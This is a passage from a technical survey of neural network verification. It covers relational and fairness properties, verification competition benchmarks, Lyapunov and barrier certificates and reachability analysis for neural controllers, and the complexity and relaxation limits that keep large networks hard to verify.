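
Each bound can fall to −0.5, so a verifier that treats the images separately cannot rule out an attack that works on both. But the two bounds add up to 1 for every δ, so the leads cannot both be negative, and no single δ fools the network on both images.

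This is the same reasoning as the weighted average that refuted an "and" of two output conditions, applied across runs. Banerjee and Singh's *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, also from 2024, uses it in a verifier called RACoon. An ordinary verifier chooses the slopes of its ReLU lines to get the best bound for one image. RACoon chooses them for several images together, along with the weights for combining the bounds, because the slopes that give the best bound for each image may not give the best combined bound.

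Checking every group of images would take too long, since 50 images already have 1,225 pairs. A verifier can instead use the bounds in a mixed-integer program to calculate how many of the images one pattern can affect. The result is an upper limit on the damage a universal attack can do to those images, but it doesn't cover other images.

### Global robustness fails wherever the label changes

Global robustness, as defined in the table, is false for every useful classifier. Suppose the domain is a box and the network gives two inputs in it different labels. The straight line between them can be divided into steps no longer than ε. Since the labels at the two ends of the line differ, the label must change between the start and end of some step. Those two points are within ε of each other and have different labels, which violates the property. Only a network that gives every input in the box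 the same label can satisfy it.

The same argument applies to fairness if the two people may also differ slightly in income or age. It also applies to equivalence when both networks must give the same label. Retraining almost always moves the decision boundary a little, and the networks disagree on inputs between its old and new positions.

The usual fix is to exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues proposed a property that requires f(x) and f(x′) to have the same label only if the confidence at x exceeds a threshold κ. Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label. The network computes this probability with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each label's score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

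For example, suppose a network with two labels has the score difference s(x) = y1 − y2 = 10x, with x between −1 and 1. The label changes at x = 0. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)), which reaches 0.9 when |s| = ln 9, or about 2.2. So the network is at least 90% confident whenever x is at least 0.22 away from the boundary. With a confidence threshold of κ = 0.9 and input changes of up to ε = 0.1, no permitted change can move such an input across the boundary, so the property holds. With ε = 0.3, it fails. The property gives no guarantee for the 22% of the domain closest to the boundary.

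A global proof of this kind can be used on new inputs without further proving, whereas local robustness needs a new proof for each one. To check whether the guarantee applies to an input, a program only has to run the network and compare the confidence with κ.

The guarantee depends on how the network expresses confidence. Multiplying both scores in the example by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but the confidence then reaches 0.9 at x = 0.0022. The network is almost 100% confident at both 0.05 and −0.05 and gives them different labels, so the property fails for κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Conversely, a network whose confidence never reaches κ satisfies the property even if it is not robust at all. Anyone reporting a proof should therefore also state the share of realistic inputs for which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

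Verifying the property requires a way to handle the exponentials in softmax. With two labels, the confidence condition is just a linear constraint on the scores, as above. With more labels, the confidence in label i is

1/(1 + Σ exp(y_j − y_i)), summed over every other label j.

If this confidence is at least κ, each term of the sum is at most (1 − κ)/κ, so label i leads every other label by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)). These linear conditions can replace the confidence condition. They allow every input that is confident enough, and some others, so a proof that uses them also proves the original property. A counterexample, however, may be an input that the original property exempts. With five labels and κ = 0.9, an input where the other four labels all trail by exactly 2.2 meets the linear conditions with a confidence of only 0.69.

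Athavale and colleagues combined two copies of the network, using their own approximation of softmax, and gave the result to Marabou. The search is much larger than for local robustness, even before it reaches the ReLUs. With ten labels, there are 90 cases instead of the nine in a local query, because any label could be the confident one.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues applied the same repair to equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, also in 2024. They require a pruned network, which has had some of its weights removed, to give the same label as the original wherever the original is confident. Their tool, VeryDiff, uses zonotopes to track the difference between the two networks. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they report a median speed-up of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN. This case favours difference tracking because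 the two networks stay close throughout.

### Fairness is easier to prove than to define

Of the properties in the table, individual fairness gives the smallest product network if the protected attribute is a yes/no input. One copy of the network receives 0 for that attribute, the other receives 1, and they share all other inputs. This leaves one fewer unknown input than in the original network, and the input region has no slanted face linking the two runs. An attribute with five values needs ten such comparisons, one for each pair of values.

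A network can satisfy this property exactly by ignoring the protected attribute, so the property doesn't fail at decision boundaries as global robustness does. Its main weakness is that ignoring the attribute is enough. If a bank deletes the attribute from the input, the property holds and no verifier is needed, but the network may still treat groups differently through other inputs, such as a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity. The comparison never reveals this because the two applicants in the specification live at the same address.

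A specification can let the postcode change along with the protected attribute, but its author must then decide which postcodes correspond, because no verifier can determine that. If the author allows every combination, the specification forbids the network from using the postcode at all, even where it carries legitimate information.

Ladner and colleagues list fairness among the areas that NNV3 covers, based on *FairNNV*, a 2024 tool by Tumlin and colleagues. NNV uses star sets to pass one region of inputs at a time through a network, which suits a local form of fairness. The user computes the decision for a real applicant, then changes the protected attribute and allows small changes to some other inputs. The decision must stay the same throughout the resulting region. This check does not need a product network, and if an applicant near the decision boundary fails, the property can still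 hold for others. However, verifying the property for past applicants does not guarantee it for new ones.

### Relational properties in the competition

The competition has included relational properties for several years in NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems. Some of these networks estimate how many rows a database query will return, and others choose the quality of a video stream. Ladner and colleagues explain that both should be monotonic, meaning that the larger of two inputs must produce the larger output. For example, loosening a database query's condition can't reduce the number of rows it matches. In VNN-LIB 1.0, a comparison of two runs with variable inputs has to be built into the network file. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of the benchmark's properties, but some of these are limits on prediction error, which need only one run.

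Two benchmarks introduced in 2026 exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0 and put the comparison in the query. Both build on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and each has 50 properties with about 100 seconds per property. Judging by their names, monotonic_acasxu_2026 compares two runs of one network, while isomorphic_acasxu_2026 compares networks with the same structure but different weights. Like the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark, they have no published description yet, so it is unclear which inputs the monotonicity properties vary or how closely the isomorphic networks must agree. The isomorphic benchmark lists 50 networks, five more than the original ACAS Xu set, so it must either count pairs or include modified versions.

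On the monotonicity benchmark, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples to all 50 properties, and CORA found counterexamples to 47. This is unsurprising because the networks' designers trained them to reproduce a table of advisory scores, and one small dip anywhere in the region breaks monotonicity. The results show that these five tools can process a query about two runs and find a violating pair, but they provide no evidence about whether the tools can prove monotonicity.

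The isomorphic benchmark is more informative. α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted the other four. PyRAT proved 40 but found none of the four counterexamples. Vibecheck and CORA found all four, and proved 34 and 28 properties respectively. Every tool had timed out on Alberti and colleagues' comparison of two networks, but the new properties may be easier to prove because they cover smaller regions or allow larger differences.

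It is also hard to tell from these scores how much relational methods contribute. PyRAT's developers say they used one, but α,β-CROWN solved more, and its description mentions only its usual linear bounds, cutting planes and branching. Those bounds keep part of the connection between the runs if the verifier subtracts the outputs before concretizing, and splitting can recover the rest on networks with a few hundred ReLUs. Difference tracking should matter more on larger networks, where splitting enough neurons takes too long.

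In all these benchmarks the runs happen side by side. *NN4SysBench* (2024), the extended version of NN4Sys, also has specifications in which the runs follow one another. A network that controls internet traffic takes the state of an internet connection as input and changes the sending rate. The new rate affects the connection's next state, which becomes the network's next input. The specification covers several such steps, so the verifier has to bound several copies of the network in sequence, along with a model of the internet connection between each copy and the next.

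## Can the stability and safety of a controlled system be checked?

A network that steers a drone or a car works in a loop, like the network that sets an internet sending rate. It reads the system's state and outputs a command, which changes the state it reads next. Engineers want to guarantee that the system is stable, meaning that it settles at a target state such as hovering in place, and safe, meaning that it never enters a forbidden state. Both guarantees cover all future time, and no verifier can chain infinitely many copies of a network.

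As an example, take a system whose state is a single number x, which should settle at 0. Left alone, x doubles at every step, much as a pole tips faster the further it leans. A controller adds a command u that pushes back, but its motor is limited to the range from −1 to 1:

x′ = 2x + u, where u is −1.5x, cut off at −1 and 1.

Here x′ is the next state, and two ReLUs are enough to implement the cutoff. As long as |x| is at most 2/3, the motor is strong enough and x′ = 0.5x. For larger positive x, the motor is at its limit and x′ = 2x − 1. Starting from 0.9, the state goes to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and then towards 0. Starting from 1.2, it goes to 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and keeps moving away from 0.

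### One step instead of all time

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step outside the target, so V(x′) < V(x), where x′ is the state that follows x. In the example, V(x) = |x| meets this decrease condition for every state between −1 and 1 except 0.

The condition covers a single step, but applying it repeatedly gives a guarantee for all time. Suppose a verifier proves that V falls by at least 0.05 whenever it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If V starts in this range, it reaches 0.1 or less within 16 steps, because the range is 0.8 wide and 16 × 0.05 = 0.8.

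If the verifier checks the condition only inside a box of states, the state may still leave the box while V falls. Engineers therefore pick a level c such that all states with V(x) < c lie inside the box. If the system starts in one of these states, V stays below c as it falls, so the state never leaves the box. All states with V(x) < c therefore belong to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at its target.

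A barrier function B handles safety. It has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0

The system starts with B at or below 0, and no step can raise B above 0, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the example, B(x) = |x| − 0.9 works if the system starts within 0.9 of the target and the unsafe states begin at a distance of 1. Unlike a Lyapunov function, B doesn't have to decrease, so the system may keep moving inside its safe set forever.

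In continuous time there is no next state, and conditions on the rate of change take its place. The spacecraft test by Yarbrough and colleagues is a barrier query of this type. The speed limit is 3.3 metres per minute, which is a circle in the plane of velocities. An octagon drawn inside that circle has sides 3.049 from the centre, and each side gives one query. If v is the speed in the direction of that side, the requirement is

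(rate of change of v) + 19.2 × (v − 3.049) < 0.

When v is at the limit, the second term is 0, so v must be falling. Below the limit, v may rise, but more and more slowly as it approaches 3.049, so it never reaches that value.

### Why the regions have holes

At the target, V is 0 and the system stays put, so V can't fall. Close to the target, V falls very little, by 0.0005 at x = 0.001 in the example. Linear bounds always have some slack, so a verifier that included the target would keep splitting the boxes around it forever.

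The specification therefore leaves out a neighbourhood of the target. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude a small cube. Another option is to require V to decrease only where c1 < V(x) < c2. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) uses a quadratic V for several systems. The states with V(x) = c then form an ellipse in two dimensions or an ellipsoid in more, and the region to check lies between two of these surfaces. In the example, this region consists of two separate intervals, from −0.9 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.9.

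A proof for the ring does not cover states in the hole, and in discrete time such a state could jump over the ring and escape. A second query can rule this out by checking that V(x′) < c1 whenever V(x) ≤ c1. This condition holds at the target because V(x′) is 0 there and c1 is positive. In the example, every state within 0.1 of the target moves to within 0.05 of it. Together, the two proofs show that the system ends up within 0.1 of its target and stays there, which is slightly weaker than showing exact convergence. To show exact convergence, engineers usually approximate the system near the target by a linear one and analyse it by classical methods.

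### Making V an output

The usual way to search a ring with a verifier that takes boxes as input is to extend the network so that it also outputs V(x). The input condition is then an ordinary box of states, and two inequalities on the V(x) output define the ring. The network file contains the controller, the equations of the system and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next.

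With V(x) as `Y[0]` and V(x′) as `Y[1]`, the assertions for the example are:

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.5) (<= X[0] 1.5)))
(assert (and (> Y[0] 0.1) (< Y[0] 0.9)))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

A counterexample is a state in the ring at which V fails to fall. The conditions are joined by "and", so the verifier may have to combine them, as in the earlier examples with two outputs. On the box from 0.75 to 1.5, V(x) is x and V(x′) is 2x − 1. V fails to fall when x is at least 1, and V(x) is below 0.9 when x is below 0.9, so each condition can hold alone. In a counterexample, neither V(x′) − V(x) nor 0.9 − V(x) could be negative. Their sum, however, is

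(x − 1) + (0.9 − x) = −0.1

for every x, so the box contains no counterexample and needs no split.

Describing the hole this way takes one inequality, V(x) > c1, however many state variables there are. A cube-shaped hole takes an "or" with two alternatives per variable, so a system with six variables needs 12. The drawback of using V is that the verifier must also bound it. If V is a trained network or a quadratic form, its bounds are loose on large boxes, and the verifier can't determine which boxes lie outside the ring until it splits them.

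### LSNC-ReLU and cersyve

Two competition benchmarks use this device. LSNC-ReLU concerns a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with a controller and a V that its proposers trained using Shi and colleagues' method. Each specification picks a random ring. Combined with the usual condition for stability in discrete time, a query asks for a state x such that

- each entry of x lies within its limits (the box)
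- c1 < V(x) < c2
- V(x′) ≥ V(x), or some entry of x′ lies outside the box

The last alternative is needed because V might also be small outside the box, where nobody has checked that it falls. With six state variables, an entry can leave the box in 12 ways, so the "or" has 13 alternatives. Some versions of the condition are stricter and require V to fall by a fixed percentage at each step.

The cersyve benchmark is about safety. It covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and its input region is the entire bounded state space. A trained certificate network V marks some states as safe, and a function h describes the constraint, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. Let V(x) ≤ 0 mean that the certificate accepts x, and h(x) ≤ 0 that x respects the constraint. A counterexample is then a state x in the box with

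- V(x) ≤ 0
- h(x) > 0 or V(x′) > 0

The alternative h(x) > 0 breaks what Ladner and colleagues call constraint satisfaction, because the certificate accepts a state that already violates the constraint. The alternative V(x′) > 0 breaks forward invariance, because the system moves from an accepted state to one that isn't accepted. The network files already contain the controller, the dynamics and the constraint, so two inequalities on the outputs are enough to state both properties.

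A certificate that accepts no states satisfies this specification, because both properties hold trivially when no x satisfies V(x) ≤ 0. Similarly, a Lyapunov function with a tiny region of attraction is easy to verify but of little use. A result should therefore always be reported with the size of the region it covers.

| Tool | LSNC-ReLU: proved | LSNC-ReLU: counterexamples | cersyve: proved | cersyve: counterexamples |
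|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| CORA | – | – | 5 | 6 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The table gives the 2026 results for the five best tools on cersyve and for NNV, one of only four tools that solved any part of LSNC-ReLU. The first five come close to a full score on cersyve, but only two tools proved anything on LSNC-ReLU. Each cersyve task comes with a certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, so the results should split evenly between proofs and counterexamples if fine-tuning repaired the flaws.

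A counterexample here is weaker evidence than in most other benchmarks, because it refutes the certificate without showing that the controller fails. If V rises at some state in a ring, the quadrotor may still settle from there, and a different V might prove that it does. In the 12 LSNC-ReLU cases, nobody has shown that the quadrotor crashes.

### Finding a V that a verifier can check

A proof can fail for a good controller because V is bad, so researchers usually train the two together. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) note in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that earlier work of this kind gave guarantees almost only for state feedback, in which the controller sees the true state. In real systems, the controller often gets only sensor readings, which is called output feedback. A second network, the observer, then estimates the state from the readings, and the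 controller acts on the estimate.

The verifier has to allow for errors in that estimate. In Shi and colleagues' version, the query's inputs are the true state and the estimation error. This doubles the number of inputs, from two to four for a pendulum described by its angle and angular velocity, and the observer adds another network to bound. V then depends on both the state and the error and has to fall over time, so a proof shows that the system settles and that the estimate becomes accurate.

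Yang and colleagues trained on counterexamples found by a fast attack and ran the slower verifier only at the end. This can produce a V that has no violations but is still hard to verify. Shi and colleagues instead train on the verifier's bounds. During training they split the state space into boxes and keep splitting the boxes with the worst bounds, so the controller and V adapt to the method that will later check them. On the planar quadrotor, they report faster verification and a larger region of attraction than with Yang and colleagues' method.

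Both groups work in discrete time. In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the rate at which V changes, which involves the derivative of a network. Li, Zhong, Hu and Zhang extended α,β-CROWN to do this in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025). They report proofs 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, the solver used in earlier work. Their training uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes the exact boundary of the region of attraction, to decide where to concentrate samples. The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. The range is this wide mostly because small differences in width become large differences in volume in many dimensions. In six dimensions, doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 64.

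Proofs for systems of this kind can still take hours or days, as tests of Fit-LRP and Clip-and-Verify showed. The quadrotor test of Clip-and-Verify covered only a thin shell of states. In continuous time, checking such a shell can be enough to show that the system stays in a region, because it can't leave without crossing the region's edge.

### Following the system step by step

Reachability analysis checks safety without a Lyapunov or barrier function. It starts with a set of initial states, bounds the controller's commands on that set, and computes a new set that contains every state the system can reach by the time of the next command. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers.

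Each set is slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. In the example, with initial states from −0.1 to 0.1, the true range halves at every step. But a tool that keeps separate intervals for x and u finds that u lies between −0.15 and 0.15, and concludes that x′ = 2x + u lies between −0.35 and 0.35. After another step the interval reaches ±1.225, which includes states from which the motor can't recover. The separate intervals omit the fact that u always opposes x. If the tool keeps u as a function of x, it gets x′ = 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x, with no error.

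Practical tools preserve such connections by describing each set in terms of the earlier sets it came from. CORA uses the polynomial zonotopes described earlier. CROWN-Reach, which is related to α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds on the controller with Taylor models of the physical system. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the error. Some error always remains. All the tools can reduce it by splitting the initial set, but they must then repeat the entire calculation for every piece.

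The method also allows requirements that a Lyapunov or barrier function alone doesn't capture. A reach-avoid property demands that the system get to a goal and keep clear of obstacles on the way. Temporal logic is a notation for such requirements, with operators like "always" and "eventually" that can carry time limits. A robot might have to satisfy

always between 0 and 6 seconds: outside the obstacle, and at 6 seconds: inside the goal.

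Over a finite number of steps, "always" is a conjunction over the steps and "eventually" is a disjunction. Negation swaps them, so a counterexample to "eventually in the goal" has to miss the goal at every step. If the goal sets a lower and an upper bound on each of four state variables, there are eight ways to miss it at each step, and 50 steps give 8^50 combinations. Tools avoid this by choosing a single step and showing that all the reachable states are in the goal at that step. This is enough to prove the property, but the method fails if different starting states reach the goal at different times and don't stay there.

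### Four tools on twelve systems

Reachability tools are compared every year as part of a workshop called ARCH. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 systems with neural network controllers. The organisers do not rank the tools, and each team tuned its own settings.

In the table, a plain number is the proof time in seconds, "violated" means the tool found a real violation, and a dash means it reported no result.

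| System (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring, stay in a box (4) | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| Cart on a spring, reach a goal, two controllers (4) | 2.4 and 4.7 | 5.9 and 7.1 | 0.04 each | 0.1 each |
| Unicycle (4) | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Vertical collision avoidance (3) | 3 proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | – | 2 proved, 2 violated |
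| Single pendulum (2) | 4.1 | 0.6 | violated | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, looser limits (4) | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits (4) | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Airplane (12) | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Attitude control (6) | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor (12) | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown | – | – | unknown |
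| Navigation, standard controller (4) | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller (4) | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole (4) | smaller start set only | unknown | – | – |

(The attitude-control result for immrax is unclear because the report's table marks it as violated and the text as verified.)

Ten of the 12 systems were settled by at least one tool, most of them within seconds. The number of state variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. All three tools that tried the airplane refuted its property within seven seconds, because a single flight path that violates the property is enough to refute it. The quadrotor has as many variables, but its property had to be proved. CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach proved the property only after the range of each of the six uncertain variables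 was shrunk by a factor of 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

The cart-pole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers 10 seconds, so error can build up over 500 steps. CORA proved the property for a start set with 40% of the original width in each direction, or about 2.6% of the volume.

Docking remained unsolved for another year. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that grows with its distance from the target:

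speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear condition, but the start set probably matters as much. At its worst corner, the initial speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, a margin of 0.007 that a slightly loose bound can exceed. JuliaReach succeeded with the initial velocities halved, which keeps the initial speed at or below 0.198, under the limit at any distance.

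The navigation results suggest that changing how a controller is trained is a better remedy than waiting for faster tools. The benchmark's two controllers have the same structure, but its proposers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. This reduced CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

Even some of the collision-avoidance proofs are weaker than they look. The pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory, and the aircraft should be safe whatever the choice. None of the tools covered every choice; they assumed that the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. The second assumption doesn't necessarily cover the worst case, because the worst choice for one step may not be the worst over ten.

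### What a proof assumes about the physics

The table gives two opposite verdicts for the single pendulum, and both are correct because the tools modelled the same network and pendulum with different controller timing. Three tools modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and they proved that the pendulum is within its limits from half a second onwards. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that react continuously. With that timing the property is false, because a simulated pendulum starting from one corner of the start set comes within the limits too late.

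Every proof in this section depends on such modelling choices. The pendulum has no friction. The unicycle is the only one of the 12 systems whose equations include a random disturbance, and that disturbance is at most 0.0001. LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. The quadrotor proofs therefore apply to this network rather than to the original equations.

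A margin in the proof can allow for some of this error. In the first example, V falls by at least 0.05 everywhere in the ring. If the real next state never differs from the predicted one by more than 0.04, V still falls by at least 0.01, and the real system still reaches the centre. States within 0.1 of the target also stay there, since the model moves them to within 0.05 and the error adds at most 0.04. An author can include the error in the query as an extra input, as with the wildfire generator.

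The limit of 0.04 still has to be justified. For LSNC-ReLU, a verifier could in principle bound the difference between the trained network and the original equations, a nonlinear relation of the kind described earlier. For a real quadrotor, the limit has to come from flight data, which cannot rule out a gust stronger than any recorded.

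## Why do large networks and some kinds of property remain out of reach?

A verifier can time out because the problem is hard for every algorithm, because the bounds are too loose, or because the network is too big for the time allowed, and the timeout alone doesn't show which. Other properties can't be run through a verifier at all, either because no verifier accepts a query of their form or because nobody knows how to state them formally.

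*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tries to make timeouts easier to diagnose. It generates robustness problems with known answers and gives each a "difficulty profile", which helps show what kind of problem a verifier fails on. A companion set of problems with known violations exposed a bug, since fixed, in a popular verifier that mishandled an "or" in the output condition and reported false properties as proved.

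### What the complexity results prove

Deciding whether a ReLU network meets linear conditions is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide every such query in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The usual proofs turn a logical formula into a network with one input per variable, much as the SAT ReLU benchmark does, so they don't settle whether networks with few inputs are easier.

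Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give a partly encouraging answer to that question in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. Fifty lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, far fewer than the 2^50 combinations of active and inactive neurons. The network is linear on each piece, so a verifier can check each one with small linear programs.

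With d inputs and n neurons per layer, one hidden layer gives at most about n^d pieces, and h hidden layers give at most about n^(hd). If the input region and the set of allowed outputs are both polytopes, the time to check every piece is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the problem size, which is polynomial overall when the number of inputs and layers is fixed.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Most of these results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem here is to decide whether the network's output is positive for at least one input, and N is the size of the problem in bits.

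- **Few inputs, one hidden layer.** No algorithm answers the question in time ρ(d) × N^o(d), whatever function ρ of d we allow. The exponent of N therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even if all the network's offsets are zero.
- **Few inputs, more layers.** With h hidden layers the question is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs. W[1], W[2] and so on are classes of problems, each containing the one before, for which experts do not expect any algorithm that takes ρ(d) times a fixed power of N.
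- **One input, any number of layers.** The question is NP-hard, which needs no assumption beyond the definition.

The proof for one hidden layer encodes a puzzle about a graph whose nodes each have one of k colours. The puzzle is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The network has k inputs, one per colour, and each input selects a node of its colour by equalling that node's number. The numbers come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum, so a sum of 10 can only mean the pair 2 and 8. The network adds a spike of height 1 for each input that equals the number of a node of its colour and for each sum that matches an edge. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if a solution exists and never exceeds 5 if none does. A fast way to check "the output is at most 5" would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. All the spikes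 lie within a limited range, so restricting the inputs to a box would not make the problem any easier.

These theorems describe how running time grows in the worst case. Verifying a particular network with five inputs may still be feasible, and trained networks may not resemble the ones in the proofs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, so the upper bound on the number of pieces is about 50^30, or 10^51. Reluplex nevertheless proved property 3 on such networks within minutes.

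Typical difficulty depends more on how many neurons are unstable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) measured this on classifiers of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Smaller convolutional, trained the same way | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
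| Smaller convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, trained with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two smaller convolutional networks have identical structure, but one took 39 times as long as the other. The network with only 500 ReLUs took longest. The verifier could not rule out any wrong label in advance on that network, but it ruled out about seven of the nine on the largest.

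Many practical queries are easy despite the theorems. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to look for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. Each query had only 45 seconds of branch and bound, yet between 1% and 5% of the main tests timed out, depending on the dataset.

### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

Better bounds could shorten the search, but there is a limit to how good they can get if the verifier relaxes each neuron separately. Consider two inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

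y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The function ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, has a maximum of 2. Each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper lines for the two neurons are (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Their sum is x1 + 2, which reaches 3. Each line is already the tightest possible for its own neuron, so no choice of slopes can bring the bound below 3. The bound is loose because the relaxation treats each neuron separately and does not capture that the two cannot both be large.

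In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues showed that many existing methods approximate a single linear program, in which every neuron has its own relaxation. They solved that program exactly, in experiments that used more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness that attacks failed to disprove, so faster or more careful versions of the same relaxation could not have closed it either.

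Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting. In the example, two splits lower the bound to 2. Suppose a network adds up 40 copies of this function, each with its own two inputs, and the claim is that the total never exceeds 100. The claim holds by a wide margin, since the true maximum is 80, but the relaxed bound is 120. Resolving a copy lowers the bound by 1 and triples the number of pieces. The verifier therefore has to resolve 20 copies, which produces 3^20 pieces, or about 3.5 billion.

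A multi-neuron constraint bounds several neurons together. Here the joint constraint ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 2, applied to each copy, proves the claim without a split. Choosing which neurons to combine is difficult. 300 unstable neurons form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, so tools consider only small groups that look promising.

Cutting planes are another way to link neurons. GCP-CROWN, an earlier part of α,β-CROWN, took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver. Zhou and colleagues found that on large networks the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out, so their method takes cuts from branch and bound instead. A cut that involves k neurons excludes only one in 2^k combinations of their states. Dropping a neuron from the cut doubles the number of combinations excluded, so the method drops neurons where it can. It also explores many shallow search trees before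 the main search to collect cuts that involve few neurons. These cuts helped on image classifiers with millions of parameters, where the solver's cuts had not. They make the search tree smaller, but the worst case is still exponential.

### Inputs, neurons and parameters

Splitting input ranges becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of n inputs once turns one box into 2^n boxes, each still half as wide as the original in every direction. The table gives this count for five competition benchmarks, using the input sizes that Ladner and colleagues list.

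| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Boxes after halving every input once |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench (networks built from minima and maxima of linear functions) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 4 |
| cGAN (images of a vehicle ahead) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 32 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | about 1 billion |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | about 10^925 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | about 10^45,313 |

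A verifier can therefore split the inputs of a network with 68 million parameters if only five inputs vary, but it cannot do so for a transformer a thousand times smaller that takes whole images as input. For image networks, it splits neurons instead. The number of cases then depends on how many neurons are unstable, but larger networks tend to have more unstable neurons, and each bound takes longer to compute.

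This approach can run out of time even on L-infinity balls. Konstantin Kaulen, who organises the competition with Ladner, trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds, and those alone took about 35 days of computing time.

The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, Kaulen proved robustness for 66.0% of images on a standard network and 60.3% on a wider one, but 6.6% of queries timed out on the standard network and 14.3% on the wider one. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one. Timeouts were less common with larger balls. At ε = 8/255, only 1.3% of queries timed out on either network, presumably because training for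 larger disturbances leaves fewer unstable neurons. That training also reduced accuracy, from about 84% to 57% on the standard network.

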